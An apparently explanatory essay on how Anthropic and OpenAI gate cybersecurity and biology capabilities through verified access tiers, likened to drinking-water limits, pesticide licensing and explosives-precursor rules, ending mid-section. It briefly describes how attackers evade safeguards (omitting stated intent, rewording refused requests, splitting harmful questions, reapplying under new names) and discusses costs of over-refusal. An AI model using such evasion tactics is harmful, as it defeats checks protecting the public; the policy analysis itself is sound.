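Anthropic's paired releases grew out of Project Glasswing, its limited release in April of Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos-class model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which did not have the cybersecurity safeguards, to Glasswing's members. It suspended both within weeks. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Mythos 5 returned for a set of US organisations after the US government approved this and lifted export controls. Anthropic released version 5.1 on 1 September, again with Fable for everyone and Mythos for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It released version 5.2 on 9 November.

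Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a customer cannot get past the safeguards by paying more.

How much the safeguards withhold depends heavily on the task. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. Anthropic attributes the 0.7-point gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap is small compared with the 22 points Fable gained on the same test between versions 5.1 and 5.2, so most scientific work evidently doesn't trigger the safeguards.

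Cybersecurity is very different. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 in June without the fallback to a weaker model, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on exploiting software flaws or on other offensive tasks. For version 5.2, Anthropic lists only the Mythos scores on its two cybersecurity tests, 76.3 and 89.6 percent.

Anthropic also has to restrict some of its less capable models. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 and 81.3 percent on those two tests, not far behind Mythos. If Anthropic had guarded only its best model, an attacker could have switched to Opus 5.5 and lost fairly little capability.

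A dialysis clinic further treats ordinary drinking water for its patients. Anthropic does roughly the reverse, giving the public the model with the most safeguards and approved specialists the same model with fewer.

### Anthropic's three cybersecurity tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos through Glasswing and its less capable models, Opus and Sonnet, through the Cyber Verification Program, which had a single level of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers on 6 October. Every tier includes all three models, but the safeguards differ between tiers.

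The tiers follow the way the security industry divides its work. Defenders investigate attacks and repair flaws. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Red teams do this as a group, often imitating a particular kind of attacker. The table draws on the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Evidence | Target review time |
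| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity or business registration; a description of the work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests; developing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations only | The above, plus proof of an established testing team or firm | Two weeks, though high demand is causing delays |
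| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks; research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | Proof of permission to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access blocks | None |

An individual who wants Defense Access has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also have to meet account security rules, which are stricter in higher tiers.

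Red Team Access requires evidence of a track record. A testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A smaller firm without one can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. A serious small firm can probably meet these requirements, but a skilled tester who works alone cannot apply for this tier.

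A company's own red team has to show that the company takes security seriously. It could do so with a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, which a classifier cannot determine from a request. But the team confirms this as a general practice when it applies for access, so Anthropic still largely takes its word about any particular test.

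Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, because most operators of critical infrastructure need to defend their systems more than attack them, and Defense Access covers defensive work. Glasswing's members get Specialized Access to current models without a new review.

Even trustworthy applicants may be turned down because of where they operate or whom they serve. In an earlier version of the rules, from October, Anthropic said it considers whether the law where an organisation operates could force it to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, since these might use the capabilities for other purposes.

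In every tier, even Specialized Access, Anthropic prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, though an attacker can get around this by not stating the intent. Classifiers may still block work that an approved user's tier allows, because Anthropic has not finished tuning them.

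### Separate permission for biology

Biologists apply for Mythos through a separate scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program. The cybersecurity tiers do not change any biology safeguards, so a bank's red team with Specialized Access gets no more help with biological viruses than a member of the public. A vaccine company that wanted to design proteins and also test its own network by attacking it would presumably have to apply to both programmes.

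The name Mythos covers more than one set of permissions. Separating them makes sense because expertise in one field is weak evidence that a user needs access in another, and each extra permission increases what a thief could do with a stolen password.

The potential benefits in biology are large. Anthropic reported in June that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. In one study, the model worked without human help, choosing where on a target a drug should bind and running the design software. It produced strong candidates for nine of the 14 targets, which Anthropic is still investigating. Fable 5's biology safeguards would have blocked a researcher without special access from doing much of this work.

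### OpenAI's programme, from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started verifying users eight months before Anthropic introduced its three tiers. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals who passed an automated identity check would get fewer refusals, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group.

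In April OpenAI added higher tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to refuse security work less often. GPT-5.4-Cyber could also analyse a compiled program for flaws without the source code, which helps with malware whose source is unavailable. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May in a limited preview, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

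The present tiers date from August, when OpenAI brought them under the name Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue at launch removed the separate screening of security requests but kept the model's own training to refuse dangerous ones. Daybreak Red went further and gave users GPT-5.6-Cyber, whose training made it more willing to help.

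OpenAI measured the difference with requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them. With Daybreak Blue, which removes OpenAI's screening, it completed 2.0 percent, because the model itself still refused nearly all of them. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 percent and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0 percent. All the requests were of the kind Red is meant for, so the test understates what Blue offers people who analyse malware or respond to break-ins.

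Anthropic's tiers adjust the safeguards around one model, while OpenAI trains separate models for its top tier. A model that refuses less can still do worse on some tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on one test, but it did worse on another that asked models to find flaws and write them up. OpenAI thinks it did worse because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

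On 5 November OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. By late November, the access each tier gave its members depended on the model they chose, according to OpenAI's Daybreak help page.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and supported earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
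| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. Only organisations can apply for Red, though a few individuals may have it as an exception. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion probably favours a firm that protects thousands of customers over one that protects only itself, even if both are honest.

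### Wide or narrow access

In April, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have opposite policies. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that access would expand to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

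OpenAI argued that attackers were already experimenting with AI and that existing models could help find flaws, so defenders should not have to wait. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to base access on objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. In February it had also pointed out that other developers would soon offer capable models, including open-weight ones. If attackers will get similar help elsewhere, refusing it to a small hospital's only security engineer does little to stop them and leaves the hospital weaker.

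Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a wide release. *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that wider access would need safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough to let useful work through. As far as Anthropic knew, no developer had built such safeguards. Until someone did, a small group could use the model to repair the most important software first.

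The size of the group matters because any vetting process makes mistakes. Suppose that one approved customer in 1,000 would misuse the model or lose control of an account, and that these failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure among *n* customers is:

chance = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of at least one failure is about 4 percent with 40 customers and more than 99 percent with 5,000. The true gap is smaller, because one large organisation may give access to hundreds of employees. Even so, a company with 40 customers can reasonably hope to avoid failures, while one that admits thousands should expect some and needs a way to limit the damage.

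A narrow programme also misses the flaws that excluded defenders would have found, and these are harder to count. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. This supports Anthropic's claim that a small group could do a lot of good. It also suggests that a larger group might have found even more, though finding a flaw helps only if somebody has time to fix it.

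The disagreement was also narrower than "thousands" against "40" implies. Most of the thousands OpenAI admitted got existing models with fewer refusals. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model, to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's case for wide access was about the models it had at the time, and it said that more permissive ones would need tighter controls. So the companies were partly disagreeing about different models. They did differ on who should bear the burden of proof. OpenAI wanted to admit any defender who could pass a check, while Anthropic chose the defenders it thought mattered most.

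### How far the two companies have converged

Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's position. In June it extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and in October it opened applications to any organisation or individual with a paid account. A volunteer who maintains free software can now apply for the latest Mythos with relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

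OpenAI has tightened access to its strongest models. In August, approved individuals could get both Blue and Red, but individuals can no longer apply for Red. Blue makes no difference to GPT-6.2 Astra, and even a company with Red needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI probably made these changes because Astra had crossed its Critical threshold.

An individual defender can therefore get Anthropic's most capable restricted model with some safeguards relaxed, but can get OpenAI's latest general models only with standard safeguards. In April, the situation would have been closer to the reverse. It doesn't follow that Anthropic now admits more people than OpenAI, or that Defense Access permits more work than Blue does on the older models.

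Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a lower tier for defensive work that individuals can join and a higher tier for attack work that is meant for organisations. Both say they review applicants rather than admit them automatically. They differ mainly in the higher tier, where Anthropic involves the US government in each Specialized review and OpenAI uses specially trained models.

### Two research proposals from 2025

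Evžen Wybitul had proposed much of this a year earlier in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, published in May 2025. Wybitul argued that a system that judges only the content of a request will inevitably refuse some honest users and help some dangerous ones. He proposed that classifiers sort a model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and that the system release an answer only to users whose verified credentials match its category. A virologist's university post might give them access to answers about virology but not hacking. Anthropic's separate programmes for biology and cybersecurity apply the same idea with much broader categories.

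Wybitul also suggested building the classifiers as small modules inside the model itself. A separate classifier is often less capable than the model it monitors, so it can miss danger in answers too complex for it to process fully. Internal modules might avoid this. But the idea was theoretical, and Wybitul acknowledged open questions about how to verify users, where to draw the categories and how to build the system. Companies have since addressed verification by using passports and business registrations. Drawing the categories remains difficult, since even experts could disagree about where checking a flaw ends and developing an exploit begins.

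*Asymmetry by Design*, which Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, released as a paper in June 2025, dealt specifically with cybersecurity. They proposed "differential access", which means giving defenders better access than attackers get. They described three approaches, to be chosen according to how risky a capability is:

- Promote Access encourages wide use of low-risk capabilities.
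- Manage Access limits riskier ones to certain users.
- Deny by Default withholds the riskiest from almost everyone, but still gives some defenders priority.

OpenAI's April programme was close to Manage Access, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing was close to Deny by Default. On this view, both companies could have been right if the extra danger from Mythos Preview was as great as Anthropic believed.

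Ee and colleagues wanted defenders to have access even in the strictest case so they could prepare for attackers gaining similar capabilities. Differential access therefore gives defenders only a head start, and its value depends on how much they repair before attackers catch up. They offered developers a process for choosing an approach but left much of the detail to further research.

### One request from three users

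Suppose three people each ask for a working exploit of a known flaw in a free software library that thousands of websites use to handle images. The exploit would take over a server running the library.

The first is a penetration tester at an established firm, whose client has authorised an attack on its own servers. The firm can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, which covers penetration tests and exploit development. Working for clients requires a further approval, which takes about a week. After that, Mythos should write the exploit. At OpenAI the firm would need Daybreak Red, and GPT-5.6-Cyber would very probably comply, since it completed 95 percent of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test.

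The second is the volunteer who maintains the library, who can get Defense Access as an individual. Mythos can then help confirm that the flaw is real and check that a repair works. A short test that makes the library crash probably counts as checking. Code that takes over a server looks more like exploit development, which Anthropic reserves for Red Team Access, so a classifier might well block it. Blue would hardly help with this request, judging by Sol's 2.0 percent.

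Under these tiers, a penetration tester can get help building a working exploit for a software library while the library's maintainer cannot, even though nobody has a better right to study it. The tester has to show a client what an attacker could really do, but the maintainer can usually repair a flaw without a working exploit. The restriction does the most harm when the maintainer cannot tell how serious a flaw is and puts off the repair.

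The third user has no approval and tells the company nothing about who they are. They get Fable or one of OpenAI's general models with standard safeguards, which will almost certainly refuse to supply the exploit. Writing "I have permission" should not change this. The user can still ask for help fixing the flaw, which may be all an honest user needs.

Anthropic's approval applies only to the approved organisation's account. If the penetration tester sent the same request that evening from an unapproved personal account, Anthropic would treat them like the third user.

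## Why a contaminant limit differs from a capability limit

A contaminant limit protects people from the water they drink, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's access tiers for cybersecurity and biology protect other people from whoever is using the model. A water regulator therefore estimates how much harm a substance would do to the user, but a developer deciding who may join a tier has to estimate how much harm the user might do to everyone else. The user also has some control over what the developer sees.

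### Sensitivity and intent

A person's sensitivity to a contaminant depends on their body, and for nitrate it depends mostly on age. A parent knows a baby's age and has no reason to lie about it, and the danger passes at a predictable age. Lowering the nitrate limit does not make any baby more sensitive.

Intent is much harder to assess than the level of a contaminant. An attacker can describe a job in the same words as a defender. Someone who was honest when a developer approved their firm can take a bribe a year later. People also adapt to the rule, so if a developer blocks requests that mention an attack, attackers will stop mentioning it.

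Some water limits depend on the user. For example, certain sites may exceed the nitrate limit if they keep the water away from babies. But that exception depends on how easily the water could hurt someone, and the people it concerns want it to work. A parent who reads the nitrate notice will keep the baby away from the tap, whereas a notice that a model can write attack code would attract attackers.

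Scientists can also be wrong about what a chemical does. The National Pesticide Information Center's *Atrazine Fact Sheet* reports that EPA concluded in 2020 that the weedkiller atrazine was not likely to cause cancer in people, but that the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of WHO, reclassified it as probably carcinogenic in 2025. Atrazine itself had not changed, whereas attackers can see which requests fail and reword them, so a developer's knowledge of how they phrase requests can go out of date even if it was once right.

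### Atrazine as a contaminant and as a tool

American farmers have used atrazine since about 1958. EPA's *Atrazine Proposed Interim Registration Review Decision* (2019) puts average farm use at about 72 million pounds (33,000 tonnes) a year, most of it on maize. Rain washes some of the atrazine into rivers and groundwater, and from there it can reach drinking water.

Atrazine is a contaminant in drinking water. EPA's *Basic Information about Atrazine in Drinking Water* gives its enforceable limit as 0.003 mg/L, the same as its health goal. People who drink water with more atrazine than that for many years could develop heart and circulation problems or reproductive difficulties. The limit is the same for everyone, including farmers who spray atrazine.

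The law treats atrazine very differently when people use it to kill weeds than when it is a contaminant. Only certified applicators, or people they supervise, may apply products that contain more than 4 percent atrazine. These are restricted-use pesticides, which the general public may not buy or use, according to EPA's *Restricted Use Products (RUP) Report*. Of the more than 300 products that contain atrazine, many are for professionals only, but some are sold for home lawns.

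A product with 4 percent atrazine contains about 40,000 mg per kilogram, roughly 13 million times the concentration allowed in drinking water. The 4 percent figure separates products that an untrained person may handle from products that require training, and is unrelated to what is safe to drink.

The training is partly for the applicator's own safety, but with atrazine the main concern is water contamination. *Atrazine*, a page from Wisconsin's agriculture department (DATCP), explains that the state restricts the chemical because field use, spills and improper disposal could affect groundwater and drinking water. A single kilogram can bring 333 million litres of clean water up to the limit, so one careless applicator can affect many other people's water. Like an AI access tier, the applicator's licence protects others from the user.

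The licence tests competence. Under EPA's *Federal Certification Standards for Pesticide Applicators*, farmers who treat their own or their employer's land have to understand labels, store and dispose of pesticides properly, recognise symptoms of poisoning and know which local conditions could lead to contamination. They can qualify by passing a test or attending a course. Commercial applicators also have to know at least one kind of work, such as forestry or treating ponds. Applicators generally need further training every three to five years to stay certified.

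Those standards don't cover an applicant's motives. That is reasonable for atrazine, which has low toxicity when swallowed, so a careless farmer is a much more likely problem than a poisoner.

Competence is also easier to test than intent. An applicant who cannot read a pesticide label will probably fail the exam, but a malicious applicant can give the same answers as an honest one. With a weapon or a hacking tool, competence makes an honest user safer but a malicious one more dangerous, so it may even count against an applicant. Anthropic asks testing firms for professional credentials and evidence of client work before it lets them use Mythos for attacks. These requirements show that a firm is skilled and has a reputation to lose, which is only indirect evidence of good intentions.

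### What licensing has not fixed

Licensing has not kept atrazine out of rivers. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump EPA's Failure to Cut Pesticide Pollution in Waterways* (2026) reports that atrazine pollutes a quarter of all river miles in the continental United States at levels EPA recognises as harmful to aquatic life. The centre is a campaign group announcing a lawsuit to make EPA set water quality standards for atrazine in rivers, a task the agency started but did not finish in 1999. EPA's *Atrazine* reports that the agency's assessment found no risk of concern to people from atrazine in food and drinking water.

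Much of this pollution probably comes from farmers who hold a licence and follow the label. Each field loses a little atrazine in the rain, and the losses add up. A licensing exam cannot prevent that, so EPA has turned to limits on the spraying itself. In 2022 it proposed to ban spraying when a storm likely to cause runoff is due within 48 hours, and to cap annual use on maize and sorghum at 2 pounds per acre. It revised its proposals in 2024. EPA's plan would still make only 1 percent of more than 11,000 badly polluted watersheds safe for aquatic life, according to a peer-reviewed study described in the Center for Biological Diversity's *EPA Atrazine Plan Will Leave 99% of Most-Contaminated Waterways Polluted* (2026).

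The risk of AI misuse is distributed very differently because it comes mainly from malicious users. One criminal can add far more danger than a thousand honest penetration testers. Screening users is therefore more useful to an AI developer than to EPA, provided it can distinguish criminals from honest testers.

### A concentration limit that guards against intent

Some chemicals need rules that deal with intent as well as competence. Explosives precursors are chemicals that someone could misuse to make a homemade explosive, though many also have ordinary uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* restricts the concentration at which members of the public may buy certain precursors. The law originally set three concentration bands.

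| Concentration | Members of the public | Professional users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to the limit | May buy without a licence | May buy without proving a professional need |
| Between the limit and an upper limit | Need a licence, if their country issues them | May buy after the seller checks who they are and what they need it for |
| Above the upper limit | May not buy | May buy after the same check |

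Each limit is a percentage by weight, so a laboratory can check it as it can a limit on fluoride. But the lawmakers were looking for a concentration at which the chemical would still do its ordinary job and be much less likely to end up in a bomb, rather than the concentration that would poison the buyer. Anthropic is attempting something similar with Fable, which is supposed to remain useful for ordinary work without being much help to an attacker.

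A licence applicant must show a real need for the stronger product. The authority also considers whether a weaker or different product would do, whether the applicant has a criminal record, and how they plan to store the chemical. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the applicant's purpose. A licence lasts three years at most, and the authority can withdraw it sooner. Lawmakers ended licensing for a few chemicals because they decided that the public had no legitimate use for the stronger product.

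The law also lets the European Commission change the limits when patterns of misuse change, because criminals can switch chemicals quickly. The Commission may therefore have to revise a limit because criminals have found new methods, whereas EPA usually revises a drinking-water limit because scientists have learned something new about the substance.

### When screening is worth the cost

Whether a developer should screen users depends on several quantities that nobody knows well, but invented numbers can show how they interact. Suppose each legitimate user gains 1 unit of benefit from a powerful model, each malicious user does 100,000 units of harm with it, and 1 user in 10,000 is malicious. Then:

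net benefit per applicant = (1 − *m*) × *p* × 1 − *m* × *q* × 100,000

Here *m* is the share of applicants who are malicious, *p* is the share of legitimate applicants who pass the screening, and *q* is the share of malicious applicants who pass.

With open access everybody passes, so *p* and *q* are both 1. Among 10,000 users, the 9,999 honest ones gain a total of 9,999 units and the other one does 100,000 units of harm. That is a net loss of about 9 units per user.

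Suppose the developer screens users, and 80 percent of legitimate applicants pass but only 5 percent of malicious ones do. The benefit falls to about 0.8 per applicant and the expected harm falls from 10 to 0.5, for a net gain of 0.3.

| Policy | Malicious applicants | Legitimate applicants who pass | Malicious applicants who pass | Net benefit per applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open access | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 100% | about −9 |
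| Screening | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 5% | about +0.3 |
| Weaker screening | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 8% | about 0 |
| Screening, with more attackers applying | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 5% | about −4.2 |
| No access | Any | 0% | 0% | 0 |

In this example, the developer can turn away many honest people without losing much. Rejecting one legitimate applicant in five loses 0.2 units per applicant, and reducing the malicious pass rate by only two percentage points would make up for it. But if that rate rises from 5 percent to just 8, the programme does no better than giving nobody access.

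The harm figure is the least certain input. It should include only the harm that the model adds. With the same pass rates and 1 malicious user in 10,000, open access is best if each malicious user would do less than about 2,100 units of harm, and screening is best between about 2,100 and 160,000. Above that, the developer should not give anyone access.

The benefit figure could easily be too low. A security engineer who repairs a widely used program helps everyone who runs it, as well as their employer. If the average legitimate user's work were worth 10 units to the world instead of 1, the benefits of even open access would roughly equal its harms. I would not trust any particular result from this model, but its main conclusion should hold with different numbers. When a rare user can do enormous harm, the share of attackers who get access usually matters far more than the share of honest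 users who do.

### Why the share of attackers can grow

The fourth row of the table is plausible because attackers may be more likely to apply than honest people. Suppose a million people could apply for access to a powerful model, and 100 of them, or 1 in 10,000, are malicious. Most honest people have no use for attack tools, so perhaps only a tenth of them, about 100,000, apply. If all 100 attackers apply, the malicious share of applicants is about 1 in 1,000. The programme then does more harm than good, even though the screening is as good as before. To break even, the developer would have to cut the share of malicious applicants who pass from 5 percent to about 0.8 percent.

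Attackers can also reapply under another name. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, a second attempt raises an attacker's chance to 9.75 percent. Honest applicants can reapply too, which raises their pass rate from 80 to 96 percent. With 1 malicious applicant in 10,000, the programme still goes from a gain of 0.3 to a very small loss.

Screening may also keep attackers away. Wybitul estimated that an identity check costs less than $2 per user and argued that it would deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. A criminal who has to show a passport may prefer an open-weight model. If only 10 of the 100 attackers apply, the malicious share falls back to 1 in 10,000. It is hard to know which effect is stronger, because an attacker who passes the check and is never caught looks like an honest customer.

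Loosening the nitrate limit in one town does not attract unusually sensitive babies, and parents who hear about it may well avoid the water. Toxicologists can therefore study how sensitivity varies among people in general and apply the result to any town. But an AI developer cannot assume that the people who apply for a restricted model resemble the public, or that next year's applicants will resemble this year's.

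### The user who sets the limit for everyone

When everyone shares one limit, the most extreme user largely determines it. EPA defines an MCL as a limit for water delivered to "any user of a public water system". A town cannot run separate pipes to homes with babies, so its nitrate limit has to protect babies, even though most adults could safely drink water with more nitrate.

Atrazine on lawns is a similar case. To assess the risk to people who use a treated lawn, EPA divided a dose from animal studies by each group's estimated exposure and looked for a result of at least 30. For one-year-olds, the result was 28 when the lawn had been sprayed at 2 pounds per acre, the highest rate on the label, and 57 at 1 pound per acre. Children are no more sensitive to atrazine than adults, according to NPIC, but they spend more time on the ground and put their hands in their mouths. The risk to toddlers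 therefore determines how much anyone should spray, including people who have no children.

A public AI model has the same problem. Anthropic does not know which of Fable's users are attackers, so it has to choose safeguards with attackers in mind, and a biochemist gets the same refusals as everyone else.

The differences between people are much larger in AI, though. Toxicologists usually allow a factor of 10 for differences in sensitivity to a contaminant. If that is too small for one person in 10,000, that person may fall ill. In the screening example, the one malicious user in 10,000 does ten times as much harm as the combined benefit to all the others. No standard factor can cover attackers, because the damage depends on what they attack and how many people rely on it.

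### What too much caution costs

Treating water more than necessary mostly wastes money. Engineers can estimate the cost in advance, and the people who pay for the treatment through their bills are largely the people it protects. EPA sometimes requires a treatment method instead of setting a maximum contaminant level, because meeting one would cost too much.

The harm from blocking AI requests is harder to see, because nobody can easily count the drugs or software repairs that the blocked work would have produced. Wybitul cites an error rate of around 0.5 percent of queries for Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard Anthropic developed before Fable 5. But if all the wrongly blocked queries came from 1 percent of users, and those users sent as many queries as anyone else, half of their queries would be wrongly blocked.

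A capability limit mainly protects people other than the users it restricts. A virologist who loses a day's work so that strangers are safer may reasonably switch to a model with weaker safeguards. A household has no comparable reason to look for dirtier water, because a contaminant limit protects the people who drink it.

Verification can restore some of the access that honest users lose to refusals. Wybitul notes that if a developer asks for credentials only when it would otherwise refuse, these users cannot be worse off, since they can still accept the refusal. That guarantee no longer holds if the developer also asks for credentials for requests it used to answer freely. Wybitul estimated that requiring verification for every query about pathogens would affect 0.85 percent of queries, and thought most developers would accept that in return for the added safety.

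Someone who needs purer water than the town supplies can buy a filter, as dialysis clinics do on a large scale. AI users cannot remove Anthropic's safeguards themselves, so they have to ask for access if they need more help than a public model provides.

### Substances that do good as well as harm

Fluoride and chlorine don't fit a simple contrast between harmful contaminants and useful capabilities. EPA's *Drinking Water Contaminants* lists fluoride as an additive that promotes strong teeth, but also lists bone disease as an effect of too much. Chlorine protects tap water from microbes, but dialysis clinics have to remove it. A water supplier can do harm by providing too little or too much of either substance, and a developer can likewise do harm by restricting a useful model too much or too little.

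Even so, one concentration of fluoride can suit nearly everybody, because its benefits and harms affect the same person at different doses. The limit that protects bones is more than five times the level recommended for teeth, so a town can choose a concentration between them. EPA's new assessment may show that this range is narrower than regulators thought, but they would still be deciding on a dose.

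Help with exploiting software flaws often can't be limited to a level that is useful to testers but not to criminals. An exploit that lets a tester prove a flaw is serious also lets a criminal break in, and one too weak for the criminal would be little use to the tester. Where such a level does exist, a developer can set the limit there, as Anthropic does when it lets everyone get help with fixing known flaws. The European limits on explosives precursors likewise depend on finding a concentration that is useful to legitimate buyers but too weak for making explosives.

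Atrazine has benefits too, but they go to the farmer who uses it to get a better crop, while people downstream are exposed to the residue. That makes it a closer match than fluoride for a hacking tool, whose user gains at a stranger's expense.

### Approving a person and checking a task

Screening also doesn't stop an approved person from doing something dangerous. Pesticide law deals with this partly by letting certified applicators use restricted products only for the kinds of work their certificate covers, as the label in the State of Washington's *ATRAZINE 4L HERBICIDE* (2024) states. Each product also has its own approved uses, so a farmer may not legally spray grapes with a pesticide that EPA has registered only for apples. But the shop that sells the product cannot see how the buyer uses it.

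The European law on explosives precursors adds a check at the point of sale. A seller must check a private buyer's identity document and licence every time, and write the amount sold on the licence. A professional buyer must state the intended use, and the seller must judge whether it fits the buyer's trade. The seller can skip this step if it checked the same professional buyer within the past year and the new order is not very different. Sellers must also report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Warning signs include a buyer who cannot explain what the chemical is for, or who wants an unusual quantity or combination.

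OpenAI likewise keeps some restrictions on people it has approved. In May 2026 it published an example in which GPT-5.5 wrote a working exploit of a published flaw for a verified defender to use in a test environment, but declined to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which fewer customers could use, carried out the attack on a test service. The request would be much the same whether or not the user owned the website. OpenAI said that wider access would require more confidence about who users were, which systems they were targeting and whether they had permission.

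Checking each request separately can miss a plan spread over many of them. Wybitul describes how an attacker can break a plainly harmful question into ordinary ones, each of which a safeguard would allow. Writing the amounts bought on a precursor licence is a simple defence against the same tactic, because a seller can see what the buyer already has bought. An AI developer would need to look at a user's requests together, which raises privacy concerns.

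A chemical seller can't see what customers do with a chemical after they leave the shop, but a developer that runs its own model can watch how people use it. The developer sees less when a customer arranges for it not to keep their data, or reaches the model through another company's platform. OpenAI has warned that such customers may face limits on its more permissive models, because it may know less about who is asking and why.

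## Keeping the grades apart

A town that supplies two grades of water has to keep the lower grade out of its drinking-water pipes. Similarly, an AI developer with access tiers has to keep a model with fewer safeguards away from people it has not approved. Recycled water and Anthropic's Mythos models are both useful to people who accept certain conditions, but their suppliers consider neither safe for everyone.

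### Purple pipes, air gaps and valves

Recycled water in the United States runs through purple pipes, according to Austin Water's *Reclaimed Water System*. Beaumont-Cherry Valley Water District, a Californian supplier, says valves, sprinkler heads and other fittings must also be purple or carry a "Do Not Drink" label. The colour warns plumbers against connecting a recycled-water pipe to a drinking-water pipe, but it doesn't prevent contamination if the two are connected anyway.

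A cross-connection is a physical link through which lower-grade water can enter a drinking-water pipe. It can go unnoticed for months because the drinking-water main often has the higher pressure, so water flows out of the main rather than into it. Backflow is the reversal of this flow. It happens if a pump on the other side produces more pressure than the main. It can also happen if the main loses pressure, for example when a pipe bursts or firefighters draw a lot of water.

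The simplest protection against backflow is an air gap. The drinking-water pipe ends above the rim of an open tank, and the water falls into the tank. Water in the tank cannot flow back into the pipe, whatever the pressure in the pipe. But the water loses its pressure when it leaves the pipe, so the building needs a pump to move it further.

A backflow preventer avoids that problem. It contains valves that open in only one direction, usually two in a row in case one sticks. For serious hazards, US utilities use a type with a third valve between those two, which spills the water onto the ground if the others leak. Springs and seals wear out, so somebody has to test these devices regularly. Washington State requires water suppliers to run cross-connection control programmes, which rely on backflow preventers, according to the state's Department of Health.

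Inspectors can also check whether two sets of pipes are connected. In Austin, Texas, an outside tester pressurises and depressurises each system in turn before recycled service begins and every year after that. If the drinking-water pipes have no pressure but water keeps flowing from a kitchen tap, that water must come from the recycled supply. Sydney Water's *Recycled water plumbing connection check* describes a version for householders, who start by turning off the recycled supply at its purple meter. If a toilet that should use recycled water still refills, it is connected to the wrong pipe.

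Testing the water itself is a poor way to catch backflow. *On Tap* (2014) explains that routine monitoring for contaminants costs too much, isn't sensitive enough and takes too long. The first sign is usually complaints about the water's taste, smell or colour, and by then some people have probably drunk it.

### A week of household water in Leidsche Rijn

In the late 1990s, several new housing estates in the Netherlands got two water supplies: drinking water and "household water", which was treated less and was for toilets, laundry and garden taps. No law set the quality of household water, according to Oesterholt, Martijnse and colleagues (2007), in *Health risk assessment of non-potable domestic water supplies in the Netherlands*. Kiwa Water Research's *Beleidsonderbouwende monitoring huishoudwater* lists the pilot projects, which included Leidsche Rijn, a large new estate at Utrecht.

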